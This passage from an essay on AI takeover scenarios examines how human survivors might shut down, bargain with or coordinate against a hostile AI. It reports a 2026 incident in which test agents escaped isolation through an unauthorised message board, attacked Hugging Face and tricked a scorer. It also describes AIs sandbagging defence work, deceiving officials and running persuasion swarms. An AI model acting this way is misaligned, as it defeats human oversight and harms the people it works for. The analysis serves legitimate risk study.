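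Keeping the sites off could be harder than switching them off, because the people living nearby would have no power. Suppose 100 communities have each cut their electricity, and each has a 2 per cent chance per month of turning it back on, perhaps to save a hospital's patients. The chance that all 100 are still off is about 13 per cent after one month and 0.2 per cent after three. Each community could reasonably think that its small power station would make no difference.

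### When the chances are not independent

These figures assume that what happens at one site or to one group doesn't affect the others. If a single order controlled all 100 sites and worked 95 per cent of the time, the chance of shutting them all down would be 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. This is the strongest reason for central command in a weakest-link task. But one captured or mistaken commander could then make every shutdown fail.

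A shared plan helps survivors who are trying to shut everything down, but it hurts them in a best-shot task, where only one group has to succeed. If 100 groups all search for the AI's weakness using the same theory, and that theory has a 1 per cent chance of being right, their combined chance is 1 per cent, and adding more groups would not raise it. They would do better to follow 100 different plans. Survivors might need to attempt the shutdown and the search at the same time.

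The assumption of independence is even less realistic against an intelligent opponent. An AI could move to the sites people seemed least able to shut down, or learn from the first group's failed attack and repair the weakness before the next group found it. Human groups could also learn from one another's failures, if they could still share what they learned.

Groups acting alone can also do harm. If each of the 100 groups has a 1 per cent chance of doing something disastrous, such as destroying the last factory that makes an essential medicine, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. The players who worried about vigilantes had a similar concern.

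Dispersal has one advantage even in a shutdown, since somebody lives near almost every site. Vermeer concludes that governments that planned together before a crisis could rely on rapid local, regional and national responses instead of one drastic global measure. Gruetzemacher suggests that the people in charge of infrastructure might need standing instructions to shut it down if nobody can reach them. Like the letters aboard British submarines, these instructions would let them act without further orders. But a storm can also cut an operator off from headquarters, and a mistaken shutdown on this scale would kill people. The instructions would also have to specify when to switch the infrastructure back on, and the right time would depend on what had happened at sites the operators couldn't see.

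Gruetzemacher proposes building robots that stop working unless people periodically renew their authorisation, with a hardware check that no software can override. Survivors could then stop the robots by withholding renewal, without having to reach each one. However, if any one of a hundred officials could renew the authorisation, the AI would only have to deceive or threaten one of them. Requiring several officials to approve each renewal would make this harder. The safeguards would have to be in place worldwide before the crisis, and companies and governments would have to accept machines that could stop working by mistake.

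### Who could bargain for humanity

If survivors couldn't shut the AI down, they might try to negotiate a settlement with it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model that political scientists use to explain wars. Two sides dispute resources worth 1. War destroys a share *d* of them, and the winner takes the rest. If humanity's chance of winning is *p*, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and the AI can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

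If humanity has a 30 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, humanity can expect 24 per cent of the original resources from war and the AI 56 per cent. Any deal that gives humanity between 24 and 44 per cent is better for both sides than fighting. Such a deal always exists if the two sides agree about the odds, because they can share what the war would have destroyed.

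Goldstein thinks humans and an AI might well fight anyway. They could disagree about the odds, since an AI's abilities are hard to measure and neither side would have fought such a war before. If each side thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect war to yield 0.56 of what there is to share. Satisfying both would take 1.12, which is more than the whole. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many would not accept that they could bargain with an AI at all.

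An AI that is growing stronger creates a commitment problem. Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 1 a year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps all the resources from then on, less the 20 per cent that the war destroys. Humanity has an even chance of winning now but will have only a 10 per cent chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. If it waits, the AI can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from fighting and will not settle for less, so humanity will get at most 0.28 a year. Even if the AI let humanity have all of the first year's resources, humanity would get no more than 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52 in total. Humanity would therefore do better to fight now, and the AI, foreseeing this, might strike first.

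Limiting the war would also be hard. Countries at war sometimes spare each other's cities to protect their own, but an AI might have no cities or civilians. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which total war is worth 0.1 to each side and limited war 0.4. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

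Goldstein's analysis covers AI with roughly human-level power. He says bargaining models don't apply when one side is vastly stronger, just as people don't bargain with the ants they step on. Even within these limits, the model assumes that each side can make a decision. Goldstein asks whether AIs would need a government to fight humanity, and answers that they could vote online, pool their money, or fight as loosely coordinated guerrillas. He doesn't ask the same question about humanity, which he treats as a single party.

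Without governments, some survivors could still offer the AI something. A general could promise that some soldiers would stop fighting, and the crew of a power station could promise electricity. Survivors with a working forum might choose a representative, as activists in Nepal did in 2025, but the activists' choice took office because a president and an army accepted it. None of these people could promise that nobody anywhere would attack the AI. Keeping that promise is another weakest-link task, since a single group could break it.

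An AI might prefer to deal with each group of survivors separately. Together, the groups in Goldstein's model might have a 30 per cent chance of winning and refuse any offer below 0.24. If they could win only by acting together, a group on its own would have almost no chance and might settle for food and safety. Goldstein cites Schelling's observation that a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. He gives this as a reason to make cooperation harder for AIs, but survivors who couldn't coordinate would be in the same position as the mob.

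The survivors would have more bargaining power if the AI still needed human labour, for example to repair power lines or run mines. They could then refuse to work, much as Montgomery's bus passengers refused to ride. Most of the passengers joined that boycott, so the bus company lost a lot of money, but the city gave way only after the federal courts ruled against segregated buses. An AI that needed only a few thousand workers could probably find them among millions of hungry people, however many others refused. A strike would not affect the AI if its robots could do the work.

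## How an AI adversary could weaken human coordination

Survivors could not organise a strike or a shutdown if the AI kept them from agreeing on one. Governments have long tried to stop their opponents from coordinating by arresting organisers, planting informers and tapping telephones. An AI could do the same, but it might also react much faster, disrupt more of the channels people rely on, impersonate people more convincingly, and argue with millions of them at once.

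No AI has yet tried to break up a human resistance movement, so the evidence comes from narrower cases, such as experiments with chatbots, online influence campaigns, and a 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked a company.

### Reacting faster than people can agree

Each week in 2019, Hong Kong's protesters reviewed the previous weekend's protests online and then planned the next. This was fast enough because the authorities were also slow. Beijing took weeks to change its position on withdrawing the extradition bill.

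Suppose the thirty neighbours need two days to agree on a new way of blocking the road, and the police need a week to counter it. The neighbours can always have their next tactic ready before the police counter the current one. If the police needed only three hours, each tactic would work for a morning, and the neighbours would need two more days to agree on the next.

AI systems already write and share ideas far faster than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched chatbots against champion debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical 54-word reply, while the chatbots produced 294 words in less than a second. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes AI agents under test at OpenAI that began exchanging ideas on an unauthorised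 message board in July 2026. More than 50 were posting within a few hours, and they very quickly found a general way to cheat on their test.

But writing and programming are the tasks an AI can most easily do quickly. An AI that learned of a blockade within a second would still need a robot, a vehicle or a human ally near the gate. Speed also doesn't help against a plan the AI hasn't discovered, and it helps less against people who don't need to confer because they are following standing instructions.

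### Shared dependence on networks

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can keep its equipment, experts and knowledge and still lose the ability to bring them together where they are needed. A town might have an engineer who can replace a burnt-out transformer, a spare in a depot 50 kilometres away, and a lorry to carry it. If the engineer doesn't know about the depot, and the guard there won't release anything without a call from headquarters, the town stays without power.

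Sienicki and Sienicki add that such failures can make themselves worse. A breakdown in communications, for example, delays its own repair because repair crews need working communications to find out where to go. Some local coordination may survive even when the wider system has failed. They offer this as a way of thinking about disasters and do not measure how much coordination a society can lose before it stops coping.

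Backup channels help less than their number suggests if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose the neighbours can reach one another in five ways, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, all five fail together on one day in 100,000. If all five run over the same mobile network and fail only when it does, the neighbours lose all five on one day in ten.

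In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). This was a forecast, and some of the companies sell security services. The warning also mainly concerned people using AI to attack. An AI acting for itself would need electricity and networks too, so destroying them could harm it as much as it harmed people. It might gain more by leaving phone networks running and monitoring calls.

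### Forged messages

A forged message can stop a blockade even if it fools hardly anyone, because it destroys the participants' common knowledge of the plan. Suppose thirty neighbours are planning a blockade, and they all get a text that seems to come from their organiser, cancelling it. Only three believe it. The other 27 recognise it as a fake, but none of them knows how many others fell for it. If each of them would go only in a group of at least 25, and guesses that ten people fell for it, all 27 stay at home.

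German officers did something similar by hand in the occupied Netherlands. From 1942 they used captured radios to impersonate Dutch agents working for Britain. One captured operator deliberately left out the security check that would have shown he was free, but his superiors in London overlooked the omission and kept sending people. The Germans caught about 50 agents, most of them as they landed.

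Digital signatures are the modern equivalent of that security check. They let anyone confirm that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key, as long as nobody can forge the signatures. They also make the Byzantine generals problem easier to solve.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected methods, so outsiders can't tell whether an attacker could use the weaknesses to forge signatures.

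The findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. So a population that prepared in time could probably still authenticate its messages, at least against the attacks found so far.

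New methods can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in use, and researchers do this work to find flaws before people rely on a scheme.

Even a signature that can't be forged shows only which key signed the message, not whether somebody stole the phone or threatened its owner. A check is also useless if the people receiving the message ignore the result, as London did.

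### Manufactured agreement

An AI could also add fake members to a movement's discussions. Suppose 1,000 members of a movement are debating a government's offer on an open forum, and 300 of them want to accept it. If an opponent adds 1,000 fake members who all favour acceptance, apparent support rises from 30 to 65 per cent. Some real members will change their minds because they think most of their friends already have, and others will leave in disgust.

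*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "malicious swarm" for a group of AI agents that could weaken human coordination. The agents keep the same identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal with differently worded messages, adapt to the responses they get, need little human supervision, and operate on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same message, which made them fairly easy to spot. A swarm could join a group months before acting and learn its slang.

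Crowds often make good judgements because their members' mistakes differ and partly cancel out. If one AI poses as thousands of members, its single opinion is counted thousands of times. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that an AI swarm could harass organisers until they withdrew from public life, or fabricate an endorsement from a civic leader.

Much of this is still projection. AI-made images, audio and fake news sites appeared during the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but they fall well short of a swarm with all five abilities. Earlier evidence is also reassuring. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the cost and slowness of human labour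 limited what this operation could try.

Defending against swarms could also harm genuine movements. Detection software looks for accounts that act together in unusual ways, but real protesters do this after a police killing or a new tax, so the software may flag them. People may accuse real members of being bots, and an opponent who wants to spread distrust might even welcome having its fake accounts discovered.

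Frightened users may then retreat to private groups where everyone knows everyone else. These groups are harder to infiltrate, but their members see less of what other groups think. Hong Kong's protesters could agree on new tactics largely because they all read the same open forum. A movement scattered across thousands of private chats would be safer from impostors but much worse at choosing a common plan.

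### How persuasive chatbots are

An AI might not need to impersonate anyone if it could talk people out of resisting. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models, for about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

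The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than a point. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than human debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for hours. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap a little. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, so the AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can say. The number of checkable claims mattered more for persuasion than whether they were true, and people could barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

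When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. An AI with unlimited time could repeat the conversation every week, but nobody yet knows whether repetition would make the effect last.

Changing what people do may be a separate skill from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found in two other experiments that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but that its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour.

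Most of these participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about topics like British government policy. Signing a petition also takes a minute and carries little risk, unlike abandoning a resistance movement or betraying a friend. Effects can be much smaller outside the laboratory, as in the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views (2026)*.

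Telling people they are dealing with an AI may not protect them much either. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Americans and Britons rated political outreach by AI about 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable than outreach by people, but their willingness to take part hardly changed.

Effects of this size would probably not break up a determined movement, but they could make a weakest-link task fail. If 100 communities all had to keep their power stations switched off, an AI that persuaded only one of them could still get electricity.

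### Trust between people who meet

People who already know one another have some protection. Someone who has worked with Rosa for ten years can ask her in person whether she cancelled the blockade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their chatbots competed only with strangers, and that their results may not apply to persuaders whom people know and trust. Seeing someone's face may matter less than having a history with that person, since research cited in the paper finds that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

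Word of mouth can also spread a plan quickly. If one person starts with the plan and everyone who knows it tells three new people each day, 16,384 people know it after a week. Real networks would be slower, because friends tend to know the same people. A week is enough time to deliver a plan but not to debate it, because an objection from a distant group has to travel back by the same route, and the AI may have changed the situation before it arrives.

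Meeting in person also brings back older dangers. The Gestapo caught Jean Moulin at a meeting he had called to keep the Resistance working together. An AI would need a human informer, a microphone or a camera to do the same, and people threatened with hunger or violence have often become informers. The safest groups would be small and rarely meet outsiders, so they would also be the least able to act with other groups.

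### A common enemy

An attack on everyone might unite people who would otherwise quarrel. Communists and conservatives worked together in the French Resistance because both wanted the Germans out. A spectacular attack would itself be a public signal of an emergency.

Some business rivals have already cooperated over the dangers from AI. In December 2026, eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, jointly supported the US government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography standards (Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists all eight). But signing a statement takes little effort, and each company protects its own customers by making the change, whatever its rivals do. Cooperation would be much harder if it meant keeping a hospital without power so that a machine on another continent stays off.

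To coordinate against an enemy, people also need it to be obvious who the enemy is. In RAND's exercises, officials could not tell whether to blame China or an AI. Even people who agree about the enemy may disagree about whether to fight it, as Paris's resistance leaders did over the truce of August 1944. An AI could encourage such a split by treating some communities well and offering them food.

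### AI on the human side

People might have AI systems of their own. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, has an ending in which a misaligned AI wins the trust of governments and then kills almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* that the hostile AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve.

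He wants each person to have a locally run AI that is loyal to that person and checks what they see online. Someone facing a super-persuasive AI would then have a slightly less capable AI to advise them. He gives the example of a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for scams and rumours. Since giving everyone a capable adviser would take a long time, he thinks the officials and programmers who make the most important decisions could get theirs first.

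Buterin also favours more dispersal. With many separate media and forums, an AI can't capture public debate by controlling one of them. If cities and countries run their own physical security on different systems, an AI can't disable them all at once. He thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, so people don't need to be certain of victory. He calls his arguments speculative, and says they are stronger if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive.

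Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the bad ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so a personal AI adviser would be no more trustworthy than the AI it was supposed to guard against. He also doubted that anyone could build good enough advisers before the leading AI was able to sabotage the project. But he agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defences.

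In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski argued that the best defensive technology would come from AI, and that if the best AIs were all working together against people, they could quietly do poor work on whatever stood in their way. Tom Davidson, who was more hopeful, suggested asking human experts and an AI separately for the most promising defences, and treating it as a warning sign if the AI missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo thought the AI would have too many innocent explanations for missing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, asked why, if defences could be expected to keep up, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

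Davidson's test might catch a careless AI, but it depends on developers being suspicious and still in control. It would be too late to start testing after an attack. Simpler tools, such as a program that checks signatures, seem more promising for survivors because they don't have to be intelligent and many people could inspect them beforehand. Such a program could expose a forged cancellation, but it couldn't determine whether thirty neighbours should accept a genuine offer.

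### Whether AIs could coordinate with one another

Separate AIs might have the same trouble acting together as separate people do. People who argued that AI could take over used to assume it wouldn't. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large charitable funder, argued that AIs no smarter than people could win through sheer numbers. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. He argued that a balance of power between different companies' AIs wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to work together against people. He assumed they would be, and compared them to rebels who avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to rise together.

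In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by METR (2026), an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

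Nobody had given these agents a leader or told them to cooperate. One agent set up the board, and another with a larger budget ended up directing much of the research into cheating. Some agents recruited "sacrificial" colleagues, who deliberately ended their own attempts in order to gather information for what they called the "collective". Human movements also produce informal leaders, but seldom within a week.

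The agents had an unusually easy coordination problem, though. Nearly all were copies of one internal model, they had similar tasks, and they all gained from the same method of cheating without having to divide anything valuable among themselves. They could also share mistakes, as when they wrongly expected the scorer to fail them if they had obviously cheated. The investigators could read roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, which people fighting an escaped AI probably couldn't do.

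The incident is therefore strong evidence that separate environments may not keep AI agents apart, but weak evidence that AIs with conflicting aims would stay united. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. The commenter GideonF replied that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three AIs shared the world equally, each would get a third, whereas people might offer 80 per cent to whichever one helped them defeat the other two.

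Finnveden doubted that humanity could credibly offer so much, and Thane Ruthenis thought that people could never enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful. Bargaining would be even harder for scattered survivors, because none of them could promise 80 per cent of the world on everyone else's behalf.
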